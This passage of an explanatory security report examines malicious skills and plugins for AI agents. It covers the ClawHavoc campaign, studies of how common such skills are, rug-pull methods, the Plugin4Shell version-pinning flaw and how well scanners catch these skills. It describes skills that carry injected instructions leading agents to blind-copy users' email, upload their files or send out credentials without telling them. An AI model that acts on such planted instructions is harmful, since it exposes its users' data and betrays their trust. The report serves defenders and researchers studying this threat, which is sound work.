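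An average success rate doesn't show how attacks differ. Suppose that 1% of attacks always work on a certain model and 99% never do, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it 500 times has a 1% chance of success, while one who tries 500 different attacks, each chosen at random, has a 99.3% chance. Variety matters more than repetition, and an agent that reads email, websites and several strangers' plugins is exposed to a wider variety of attacks than one that uses a single plugin for years.

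The same reasoning applies to tests in which no attack succeeds, such as the 720-attempt test that Anthropic commissioned. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.4% would still be consistent with that result at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker making 500 independent attempts would have a better than 85% chance of succeeding at least once. The test covered only 72 scenarios, so its attempts were probably not independent, and the true rate for new kinds of attack could be higher than 0.4%.

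## How common are malicious plugins, and who publishes them?

Studies of public skill registries in 2026 found that about 0.1% to 17% of skills were malicious. The highest figures come from ClawHub in early February, around the time of an attack that the security company Koi (2026) named ClawHavoc.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first malicious skill on ClawHub appeared on 27 January 2026 and posed as a trading bot for the prediction market Polymarket, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. A few more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, which did almost no security review.

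The attackers chose names that people were likely to search for. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 34 Polymarket bots and 17 skills for Google Workspace. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's command-line program, to catch people who mistyped it. The skills came with 500 to 700 lines of documentation, which made them look like serious work. Antiy CERT thinks the attackers probably wrote this documentation with AI.

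Like the calendar skill described earlier, the main campaign used a false prerequisite. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not inspect. On a Mac, it was a command to paste into the terminal. The same text can deceive both people and agents. Koi and Antiy CERT mostly describe people following these steps, whereas Guo and colleagues describe agents following them.

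The Mac version installed Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It can collect saved passwords, browser data, login keys, Telegram chats, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows version could record keystrokes. Neither company reports what the malware took from particular victims.

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, discovered the ClawHavoc campaign by using an OpenClaw agent to audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Yomtov validated the results and counted 341 malicious skills, 335 of which Koi attributes to ClawHavoc. Of the other six, two were working market-search tools that also gave the attacker a command line on the user's machine. A third, a weather skill, sent OpenClaw's file of keys to an outside address. The last three downloaded their Mac malware from the same server as ClawHavoc, so they may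 belong to it too.

By 3 February, ClawHub had removed many of the skills by hand. Steinberger also added a button for reporting skills, and ClawHub hid any skill that three users reported. However, on 17 May an account published two skills that used the same kind of false prerequisite but a new server and different Mac malware. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found both still available for download.

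### From 17% to 0.1%

The highest share comes from Bitdefender, which, according to Unit 42, reported in early February that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed carried malicious payloads. Two days after Koi's announcement, the security company Snyk analysed a copy of every skill ClawHub had ever hosted. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) report that they confirmed 76 malicious skills but did not have time to review everything their scanners flagged.

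Academic researchers have since published much larger studies. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran suspicious skills in a sandbox and counted only those that two reviewers then judged malicious. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned seven registries and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) scanned three, and both studies reviewed the flagged skills by hand. The most recent count, *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), covers skills scanned between 28 July and 25 August and relies on scores from a language model.

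| Study | Registries and date (2026) | Skills | Malicious | Share | Test of malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Company's own audit |
| Koi, update | ClawHub, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% | Company's own audit |
| Pandey and colleagues | skillsmp and ClawHub, July to August | 6,309 | 206 | 3.3% | Language model's score |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, 3 February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Scanners, then partial manual review |
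| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Seven registries | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% | Scanner, then manual review |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp, January | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Behaviour in a sandbox, then two reviewers |
| Etteib and colleagues | LobeHub, ClawHub and skills.sh | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% | Scanner, then two reviewers |

Timing explains a large part of the difference. Koi published its count the day after the mass upload, when ClawHub was still small. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that the registry had 68,096 listings by 14 July, of which the same 341 skills would have made up 0.5%. Etteib and colleagues collected 30,228 skills from ClawHub and confirmed 48 of them (0.16%) as malicious, but their scanner concentrates on written instructions, so it could have missed attacks in scripts.

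Counts also depend on whether they include removed skills. In the first five days of February, Koi counted 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, Snyk confirmed 76 and Antiy CERT found 1,184. Antiy CERT searched the registry's history, including packages that ClawHub had taken down, and may have counted several versions of the same skill. Snyk also used historical data but counted each skill once.

The definition of a malicious skill can change the result even more. On skillsmp, Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 136 of 73,193 skills as malicious (0.19%), whereas Pandey and colleagues found some sign of a threat in 260 of 3,947 (6.6%). About a third of the listings that Pandey and colleagues flagged, across the two registries they studied, were tools openly meant for offensive security, which Liu, Chen and colleagues treated as benign. Pandey and colleagues also left out the most popular and the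 least used skills, and when they scanned 89 skills again, 16% of the verdicts changed. They warn against treating their figures as rates for a whole marketplace.

*Context Matters* (2026) shows that the share of skills flagged in a single registry varies widely with how many scanners must agree. On skills.sh, 19.29% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but of the 27,111 skills that five scanners all examined, only 33 (0.12%) were flagged by all five.

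The three large studies with manual confirmation found roughly similar rates, about one to three malicious skills per thousand, but these are minimum figures. Liu, Chen and colleagues limited each sandbox run to 60 seconds and later rechecked 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed. They had missed attacks in 1.9% of the rechecked skills. At that rate, the full set would contain about 78 more malicious skills, raising the overall rate to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that had not activated during the test. The researchers do not count these as malicious, but if a fifth of such skills in the full set were, the overall rate would be about 1%.

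### Malicious, flawed or merely powerful

Much higher figures circulate for skills with security problems, but these are not counts of malware. The best known, 26.1%, comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who analysed 31,132 skills collected in December 2025. They searched for 14 patterns and called any match a vulnerability. They say the term covers deliberate attacks, careless code and patterns that are merely dangerous, such as overly broad file access, and that their method cannot reliably tell these apart, so 26.1% is the share of skills that deserve a closer look.

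Their narrower figure of 5.2% covers skills with patterns that "strongly" suggest malicious intent, but these are not confirmed attacks either. A month later, a team with some of the same members collected skills from the same two registries for the sandbox study and confirmed only 0.16% as malicious, about a thirtieth of that share. Removals may have lowered both figures. Liu, Wang and colleagues had to exclude 17.3% of the skills they first found because the files were no longer online.

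Snyk's scanners found a critical issue in 534 of the 3,984 ClawHub skills (13.4%) and issues of other severity in 1,467 (36.8%). The lesser issues included instructions that made an agent print passwords in its output. Such a skill can put its user at risk, but its author may only need to correct it. Wang, Wang and colleagues confuse flawed skills with malicious ones when they write in a research paper that Snyk documented 1,467 malicious payloads. Snyk's technical report confirms only 76.

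A skill can also be risky without being malicious or badly written. Pandey and colleagues found evidence that half the skills in their sample could run shell commands. They found all three parts of Willison's trifecta in 628 of the 6,309 skills. Four in five of the skills they rated as giving high or critical exposure had a benign verdict.

Experts also disagree about individual cases. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes a middle group in which the same capability may be legitimate or unacceptable, depending on who wrote the skill, what they disclosed and how much authority the agent has. Two researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills for Etteib and colleagues and confirmed 131 as malicious, while 121 remained in dispute.

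### A few accounts publish most of the known malware

Antiy CERT traced its 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, and the two most active had published 90% of them. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts, and two of those accounts had published 81% of them. Their method may exaggerate this concentration, because they started from public reports and then searched for other skills by the same accounts.

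The sandbox study, which did not select skills by author, found a similar pattern outside ClawHub. One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%). Each of the 85 imitated a different brand, in industries from finance to healthcare, and contained the same 26 lines of text. The text stated that users' credentials would stay private, while the skill installed software from the attacker's server.

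A single prolific attacker can therefore greatly increase a registry's malware rate. Without the ClawHavoc skills, Koi's count falls to 6 of 2,522, or 0.24%, which is within the range of the large academic studies. Without the brand imitator, the sandbox study's rate falls from 0.16% to 0.07%.

The number of accounts may overstate the number of people behind them. Etteib and colleagues found five groups of skills, 19 in all, that used the same attacker-controlled servers even though their authors appeared independent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw attackers republish a skill under a new name or account. Banning a prolific account can remove hundreds of skills at once, but under ClawHub's original rule the attacker needed only another week-old GitHub account to return.

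None of these studies identifies the people responsible. Antiy CERT infers a financial motive from the malware's focus on cryptocurrency wallets and developers' credentials.

### Less obvious attacks

Etteib and colleagues confirmed 131 malicious skills. Of these, 49 were openly malicious, for instance with the word "stealer" in the title. The other 82 looked like ordinary tools, and the researchers classed 35 of them as credential theft and 34 as malicious installers.

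One hidden skill, described as a tool for preparing a software project for release, collected every file likely to contain passwords or keys and uploaded them to a location labelled "team shared storage" without asking for confirmation. Another, described as a stock analysis tool, sent each request through a server whose address and login were written in the skill's text. Whoever ran that server could read the requests and alter the replies without running a command on the user's computer.

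Some skills exploit the agent's ordinary work. In the sandbox study, an email skill instructed the agent to send the attacker a blind copy of messages without telling the user. Another copied a legitimate presentation skill almost exactly but added three lines that made the agent upload the user's files. Liu, Chen and colleagues found attacks that override the agent's instructions in only 24 of the 157 skills, while 118 skills downloaded and ran outside code and eight did both.

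Unit 42 found two skills on ClawHub that made money for their publishers without installing malware or stealing passwords. One gave financial advice but directed users to products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet for the launch of a new token, which let the publisher buy at the lowest price before giving the agents their share. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned their publishers.

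### Missing victims and private registries

Nobody has counted the people these skills harmed. According to Antiy CERT, 60 of the malicious packages were still online on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads in total. People may download a skill without running it, and researchers who scan a registry may add to the total. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate download figures, but they do not estimate by how much. ClawHub also counts installs, but Xiong and Zhang found that its count is too low.

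An owner's risk of installing malware can also differ from the registry's overall malware rate, because people choose skills by name and purpose. In early February, someone looking for a cryptocurrency tool on ClawHub faced a much higher risk than someone looking for a style guide. Popularity is only a limited sign of safety. In the sample from Pandey and colleagues, the share of ClawHub skills with signs of a threat fell from 4.6% in the least downloaded group to 2.0% in the most downloaded, but on skillsmp the share did not fall as the number of stars rose.

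Little is known about plugins outside the public skill registries. Liu, Chen and colleagues did not cover private repositories, skills that companies distribute internally, official collections or MCP servers. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of MCP servers, but this does not show how common malicious skills are in a company's private registry. Even the public counts go out of date quickly. When the sandbox team checked again later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January.

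## Can a plugin turn malicious after it has been approved?

An owner's approval covers a plugin only as it was when it was reviewed, just as a registry count covers plugins only as they were on the day of the scan. The agent uses the plugin days or months later, and its text or code may have changed by then. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and security researchers call a harmful change after approval a rug pull.

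The gap between what was reviewed and what runs is wider for agents than for most software, because approval of a skill usually carries over to later versions. Some of the text that steers an agent is also missing from the reviewed files, because it comes from a server or a web page during use.

A plugin can turn malicious after approval if its author publishes a different version, a server changes what it sends, a page the plugin links to changes, or a stranger takes over its download address.

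### A new version from the same author

An early case was postmark-mcp, an MCP server on npm that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. According to Koi, fifteen versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16, released in September 2025, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package.

Each message still reached its intended recipient. A confirmation prompt would not have revealed the copy, because the server added it after the model had made its tool call. Koi estimated that the package had exposed about 300 organisations, assuming that a fifth of its roughly 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use.

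In August 2026, Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, described a similar method that used skills. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, attackers copied existing skills on Vercel's skills.sh registry and published them under names close to the originals. The copies were harmless at first. Once they had many installs, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and send them out.

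One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. That total is not a count of separate users, and Zenity could not say how many people had fallen victim. It may also overstate the exposure because someone who installed a clone early and never updated it may have only the harmless version.

Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity identified, which supports Zenity's account of the skills but does not confirm its install figure. Removing a skill from the registry does not delete copies already installed. Zenity also found hundreds of package names that somebody had reserved, apparently for later attacks, with empty packages that contain nothing for a scanner to flag.

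### A server that changes its answers

The operator of a remote MCP server can change its code at any time without publishing a new version, and users have no copy to compare it with. The server also resends its list of tools when the harness reconnects, so the model may read different descriptions from the ones the owner approved.

In 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated this risk by building a server that first offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. After the user approved the tool, the server replaced the tool's description with hostile instructions for using a trusted WhatsApp server.

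A harness can store a fingerprint of each tool's description and ask for approval again if the fingerprint changes. Fingerprinting does not work for a tool's results, which normally differ from call to call. A server can return harmless results for the first few calls, while the owner is trying it out, and put hostile instructions in a later result.

### Instructions behind a link

A skill can become dangerous without changing if it sends the agent to a web page for instructions. AIR, a company that sells security products for agents, tested this in June 2026 with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to design a web page using Google's design tool Stitch. AIR said the preparation took less than an hour.

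Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found no malicious line in the skill's file. The skill told the agent to install Stitch's software kit, treat the kit's online documentation as authoritative, and handle the set-up without bothering the user. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same for a new product that changes often. The only thing wrong was the documentation's address, which belonged to AIR, not Google.

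At first, the link led to the real Stitch documentation. AIR replaced the page only after many people had installed the skill, according to the German blog post *Fake-Skill umgeht Scanner*. A criminal could have used the new page to make agents download and run a program, but AIR's version collected only the user's email address. The scanners AIR tried had passed the skill because they examined the package, not the page behind the link.

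AIR also showed how easily a skill can gain credibility by association. It submitted the skill to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it within days. It then bought an Instagram advertisement. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports AIR's claim that the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts.

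Nobody outside AIR has confirmed that number. The method is well documented, though, because Hoppe could check the experiment's public traces on GitHub, including the submission, the review and the file itself. Three months later, Hoppe found that the file was still available. Unless someone edits the link, the safety of every installed copy depends on who owns that web address.

### A source that changes hands

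Plugin catalogues often store only the address of a plugin's code repository, the online folder where a project keeps its files. If a developer renames or deletes their account, someone else may be able to register the old name and publish different files at the same address. An attacker who steals the developer's login can also replace the files.

AIR, which calls such takeovers SkillJacking, counted 925 hijacked skills already in use and put the number of affected agents at 134,000. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* describes the hijackings as AIR's discovery, but the summary in AIR's *Plugin4Shell* does not make clear whether criminals or AIR's own researchers took over the repositories.

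The figure's meaning depends on who took over the 925 skills. If criminals did, that is more than twice as many malicious skills as any of the large academic studies confirmed by hand. If AIR did so as a demonstration, the figure measures how many skills were open to takeover. No outside source has confirmed the 925 skills or the 134,000 agents.

### What a pin protects

The usual defence against later changes is pinning a plugin to the version that was reviewed. For plugins stored with Git, a marketplace can record a commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint of one state of the code. Any change to the files produces a different hash, so a new owner of the repository should not be able to pass off other code as the pinned version.

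| What changes after approval | Does a working pin prevent the harm? |
|---|---|
| The author publishes a harmful version | Yes, until someone moves the pin to that version |
| A remote server changes its tools or results | No, because the user has no copy of the server's code |
| A linked web page changes | No, because the pin fixes only the link |
| A stranger takes over the repository | Yes, although the stranger can delete the pinned version |

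Marketplaces for Claude Code can pin a plugin's version, but pins are optional and many installations may lack one. The software company Red Hat (2026) describes plugin updates in Claude Code as having no version pinning and no check on the content, which fits the entries without a pin. Someone who reinstalls one of these plugins gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment, so one malicious change reaches everyone who installs it afterwards.

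Even when pinning works, it covers only the plugin's own files. Red Hat points out that a skill may call a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server.

### How Plugin4Shell defeated pinning

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it named Plugin4Shell. The programming agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it, which made pins unreliable.

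The cause is how Git looks up names. A repository can contain several branches, or parallel versions of a project, and developers can name them almost freely. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that when a branch has the same name as a commit hash, Git uses the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore put different code in a branch named after the pinned hash. The agent installed this code but reported that it had installed the pinned version.

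Claude Code, Codex and Copilot shared this weakness. Gemini CLI first fetched the correct commit but then selected the files through a temporary label, which a branch could also imitate. A single line of code that compared the hash of the installed files with the pin, and stopped if they differed, would have prevented either attack.

The version that affected three of the agents works only on hosts that allow branches with hash-like names. Help Net Security reports that GitHub rejects such names, while Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers accept them. A marketplace could protect users of those three agents by listing only plugins hosted on GitHub. But AIR notes that this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and would not help users of Gemini CLI.

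Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace approves a new version and moves the pin to it, the agent downloads the plugin again, and that download lacks the same check. The attacker's code could therefore reach people who had installed the plugin long before, even if they did nothing.

Copilot's updates are more restricted. According to GitHub's documentation, plugins from the built-in marketplace update automatically when a session starts in a trusted folder, but users have to turn on automatic updates for marketplaces they add themselves. Settings in a project's own files, which a stranger may have written, cannot turn them on.

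AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem, though postmark-mcp and ClawHavoc had already reached users through public catalogues. Unlike those earlier attacks, the flaw also endangered people who had reviewed a plugin and pinned it. This is a serious failure because even a company with strict rules would have had no reason to review the plugin again.

However, AIR goes too far in saying that the flaw exposes anyone who installs marketplace plugins in these agents. An attacker must control a repository that a marketplace lists and, except with Gemini CLI, that repository must be on a host that accepts the misleading name. AIR argues that its hijacking study completes the attack by showing that takeovers happen at scale. But an attacker can exploit the flaw through a hijacked repository only if it meets those conditions, and it is unclear from the figure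 of 925 how many do.

### Two fixes out of four

AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September and published the results in *Plugin4Shell* (2026) on 6 October.

| Agent | Vendor's response | State in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix to AIR on 17 June | Fixed in version 2.1.179, but the release notes do not mention it |
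| Codex | OpenAI added a check of the installed version | Fixed in version 0.146.0 and listed in the changelog |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub said its platform blocks hash-like names | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | Google said it was retiring the product | No fix planned |

OpenAI's public changelog entry is the best outside confirmation of the flaw, since it describes a check that the pinned version matches the installed one. The version number for Claude Code comes from AIR, which says Anthropic confirmed the fix.

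GitHub's response, reported in ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, is correct for plugins that GitHub hosts, but Copilot also accepts plugins from any Git address. GitHub's documentation describes pinned installs as "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves". Without a check in Copilot itself, that description is not true of a plugin hosted on Bitbucket.

Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not fix Gemini CLI and directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity. Help Net Security reports that Antigravity lacks the pinning system that the attack exploits. Switching therefore avoids this flaw but leaves users without the protection a working pin would provide.

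By 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. Digital Matters found none later that month either. Many companies look for outdated software by matching installed versions against CVE lists. Without a CVE number, the flaw would not cause those checks to flag an old copy of Claude Code. Anthropic's release notes listed changes to dropped connections, scrolling and plugin loading speed, and did not indicate that the update was urgent.

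### Automatic updates or fixed versions

The Claude Code release shows the risk of avoiding updates. Owners who accepted the June release had the Plugin4Shell flaw repaired three months before AIR published the details, while those who kept an older version still had the flaw. With postmark-mcp, however, the newest version introduced the hidden copying, so people who stayed on an earlier version avoided it.

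Automatic updates install whatever the source publishes, so they help when the next release is more likely to fix a flaw than to introduce an attack. That is reasonable to expect of the harness itself, and OpenClaw's 470 advisories in under three months show how quickly an old version can accumulate known weaknesses. It is less safe to assume for a plugin by an unknown author, especially a short skill with little code to fix. For most owners, it makes sense to update the harness promptly and pin third-party plugins, provided that somebody reviews new versions and moves the pins, because a pinned plugin otherwise keeps its old flaws.

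Waiting a few days before installing a plugin update gives other people time to discover a malicious version, but it leaves known flaws unpatched for longer and works only if somebody is looking. Waiting would not have helped against AIR's test skill, because the attack came through the linked page and needed no update.

Noma argues that skills resist rug pulls better than many MCP servers, according to Help Net Security. A skill is usually a set of static files that someone has to update by hand, whereas a server configured to use the latest version may fetch new code every time the agent loads it. Anyone can check this in an agent's configuration.

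The advantage of skills has limits. AIR could change what its test skill made agents do, even though the skill itself was static. A skill also loses much of the advantage when it is part of a plugin that updates in the background, as plugins do by default in Claude Code and Codex.

Noma recommends pinning MCP servers to a fixed version, which gives a local server much the same protection as a static skill. With a remote server, the operator decides which version runs, and the owner can only limit what a connected agent can do.

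## Do scanners catch malicious plugins?

Pinning a plugin helps only if someone has verified that the pinned version is harmless. Registries leave most of this checking to scanners, programs that inspect a plugin and label it clean, suspicious or malicious. The best scanners catch more than 90% of malicious skills in tests. They also flag some harmless skills, and because malicious skills are rare, most alarms in a real registry could be false.

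### How scanners inspect a skill

The simplest scanners search a skill's files for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads a program or a path to stored passwords. They are fast, and anyone can check why a rule fired. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate version that also traces whether code sends credentials to the network. This version caught 93% of the test skills that stole data, but only 5 of 12 with prompt injections and none of the 11 that destroyed files. A script that deletes the owner's project can use the same command as one that clears temporary files, so a rule that caught the first would also flag the second. Among 138,133 real skills, the scanner gave its highest scores mostly to legitimate security tools.

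A second method compares files with known malware. Google's VirusTotal pools the results of about 70 antivirus engines. It rarely raises a false alarm, but it has little to match when an attack is new or consists only of written instructions.

A language model can check whether a skill's instructions and scripts fit its advertised purpose. This can reveal an attack written in plain English, but text in the skill may also mislead the model. Hybrid scanners combine fixed rules with a language model.

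The slowest method is to run the skill in a sandbox and record what it does. A sandbox test can miss an attack that doesn't start during the test, and some malware stays inactive when it detects a sandbox.

### Twelve configurations, one benchmark

Guo and colleagues ran 12 scanner configurations on the 3,944 malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* and on 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they treated as harmless. The table shows eight of the configurations. Recall is the share of malicious skills that a scanner flagged.

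| Scanner | Method | Recall | False alarms in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco, with language model | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 2,542 |
| Cisco, rules only | Rules | 35.6% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 |
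| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 858 |

The scanners that caught most of the malicious skills also flagged hundreds of harmless ones, and those with few false alarms missed most attacks. Skill Security Scan flagged a larger share of the harmless skills (21%) than of the malicious ones.

Most scanners did much worse when the attack was in the written instructions rather than the code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of code attacks but only 74.8% of instruction attacks. Cisco's scanner caught 96.5% and 83.1% when it used a language model, but with rules alone it caught just 18.7% of instruction attacks. The paper's abstract reports a similar collapse for Sentry, the strongest scanner, but in the paper's results Sentry's full mode still caught 97.6% of instruction attacks. Sentry's advantage may come partly from its model, since it used Claude Haiku 4.5 while the other two used GPT-5.4-mini.

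Guo and colleagues explain that harmless skills, like malicious ones, assign the agent a role, set rules and ask it to install programs. A scanner therefore has to judge whether an instruction serves the advertised task. Attacks that slant an agent's answers were especially hard to recognise, and AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's language-model mode each caught only about a third of them.

Tools made for related problems did poorly at detecting malicious skills. Attention Tracker, a prompt injection detector, flagged all 7,944 skills, harmless or not. GuardDog, which scans for malicious software packages, raised 49 false alarms but caught only 15.4% of the attacks.

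### Why VirusTotal scored both 21.6% and 87.9%

VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the malicious skills in the full benchmark, but 87.9% of the 703 that attackers had published. Most of those 703 used the false prerequisites described earlier, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the 609 that delivered malware. It caught only 3 of the 33 that mainly stole credentials and 3 of the 18 that mainly sent out other data.

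The researchers generated nearly all of the other 3,241 skills to cover many types of attack about evenly. VirusTotal caught about 7% of these 3,241 skills.

The higher figure is a fair guide to the campaigns of early 2026, but VirusTotal's recall would fall if attackers switched to written instructions. The figure may also be somewhat too high, because Guo and colleagues found the published skills through public reports, which antivirus companies could use as well. The count of four false alarms may likewise be too low, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's own screening, which by then included VirusTotal.

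### Scanning on ClawHub

OpenClaw added VirusTotal scanning to ClawHub after the ClawHavoc campaign, Underhill (2026) reported on 9 February in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub looks up each new skill's fingerprint at VirusTotal and uploads the whole package if no earlier analysis exists. Code Insight, a VirusTotal feature that uses Google's Gemini model, then reads SKILL.md and the files it refers to and summarises what the skill does.

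Plugins judged benign are approved automatically, those judged suspicious get a warning label, and those judged malicious are blocked immediately. Daily re-scans can catch later changes to the package, but not changes to a web page the package links to.

OpenClaw called the partnership "not a silver bullet". It warned that a harmful instruction in ordinary language "won't trigger a virus signature" and that a carefully written prompt injection will not appear in a threat database. Code Insight helps because it reads the text, but OpenClaw told users that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe.

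Later research supports that warning. The *MALSKILLS* study by Wang and colleagues found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks, 230 of them on ClawHub. The registries had not yet confirmed these findings. The count doesn't separate skills that had passed as benign from those that carried a warning, so it doesn't measure how often ClawHub's scanners were wrong.

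By May, ClawHub was also using fixed rules and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that looks for risky instructions and excessive authority. A language model issues the final verdict based on the scanners' results and other information about the skill. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, examines the results for 67,453 skills. At least one of the three scanners flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.69%. Of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector only 6.8%.

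The scanners look for different things, so some disagreement is expected. Xiong and Zhang compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers assessed 180 skills without seeing the scan results and marked any that had a definite problem worth a human check, which is a broader standard than malice. ClawHub's language-model scanner caught an estimated 61% of these, VirusTotal 25% and the fixed rules 22%. The reviewers would have marked 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The 180 skills were drawn from only 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry.

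### Watching what a skill does

An attacker can change how a skill looks without changing what it does. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that malicious skills disguised this way evaded most install-time scanners. They therefore built SkillDetonate, which runs each skill with an ordinary agent in a sandbox.

SkillDetonate tracks sensitive data. When the agent or a script opens a file such as a login key, it receives a unique marker instead of the real contents. If the marker later appears in the model's output, that text must have come from the file. SkillDetonate also records which files each program reads and writes. Once a program has read marked data, SkillDetonate treats everything the program writes afterwards as sensitive, so encrypting the data does not hide it.

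The detector reports a skill if sensitive data goes to a network address that is not on an approved list. It also reports skills that write outside permitted folders or run programs from untrusted sources. If a skill creates new instruction files during the test, the agent follows those too.

SkillDetonate detected 97% of synthetic attacks, averaged over original and disguised versions, and 87% of real ones. The real attacks were 622 of the 703 published skills in *MalSkillBench*. Ji and colleagues left out the other 81 because their harmful behaviour could not be reproduced in a single Linux sandbox. If those counted as misses, the detection rate for real attacks would be about 77%.

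The false alarm rate was 2%, or three alarms in 150 runs of harmless skills. Without the markers it rose to 16%, because many harmless skills also read a sensitive file or use the network.

Most of the real attacks that went undetected did so because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it. Others needed a server or an account that the sandbox didn't have. A clean run is therefore weak evidence of safety. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) likewise does not treat a failure to reproduce an attack as evidence that a skill is benign.

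Install-time scanning is still useful. Cisco's scanner caught 98.6% of the same real skills in their original form, more than SkillDetonate's 87.6%, but only about 10% once they were disguised. It took 21 seconds per skill, compared with 153 for SkillDetonate. On a single machine, SkillDetonate would need about four months to test all 67,453 skills from the ClawHub study.

Sandbox results can also help other scanners avoid false alarms. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) gave a language model both fixed-rule findings and sandbox records for 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. The model caught 85% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner, run with a language model, also caught 85% but wrongly flagged 40. The two systems used different models, so the sandbox may not account for the whole difference. *SkillSentry* (2026)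 describes another way to reduce false alarms, by running each task with and without the skill and reporting only harmful effects that appear when the skill is used and not otherwise.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a 2% false alarm rate causes trouble when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, of which 0.16% are malicious, as in the large sandbox study described earlier. A detector with 97% detection and 2% false alarms would give these results:

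| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 155 | 5 | 160 |
| Harmless | 1,997 | 97,843 | 99,840 |

Of the 2,152 flagged skills, only 155, or about 7%, are malicious. In general, if *p* is the share of malicious skills, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flagged skills that are malicious is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Even if the detector caught every malicious skill, only about 7% of the skills it flagged would be malicious. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.16% for half of the flagged skills to be malicious. Even without these improvements, the detector would have been far more useful on ClawHub in early February, when Koi counted 11.9% of skills as malicious, because about 87% of its alarms would have been correct.

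The 7% is a rough estimate because it depends on a 2% false-alarm rate, which comes from three false alarms in 150 test runs. If the runs were independent, that result would be consistent with a true rate between about 0.4% and 5.7%, so the share of alarms that are correct could range from under 3% to about 28%.

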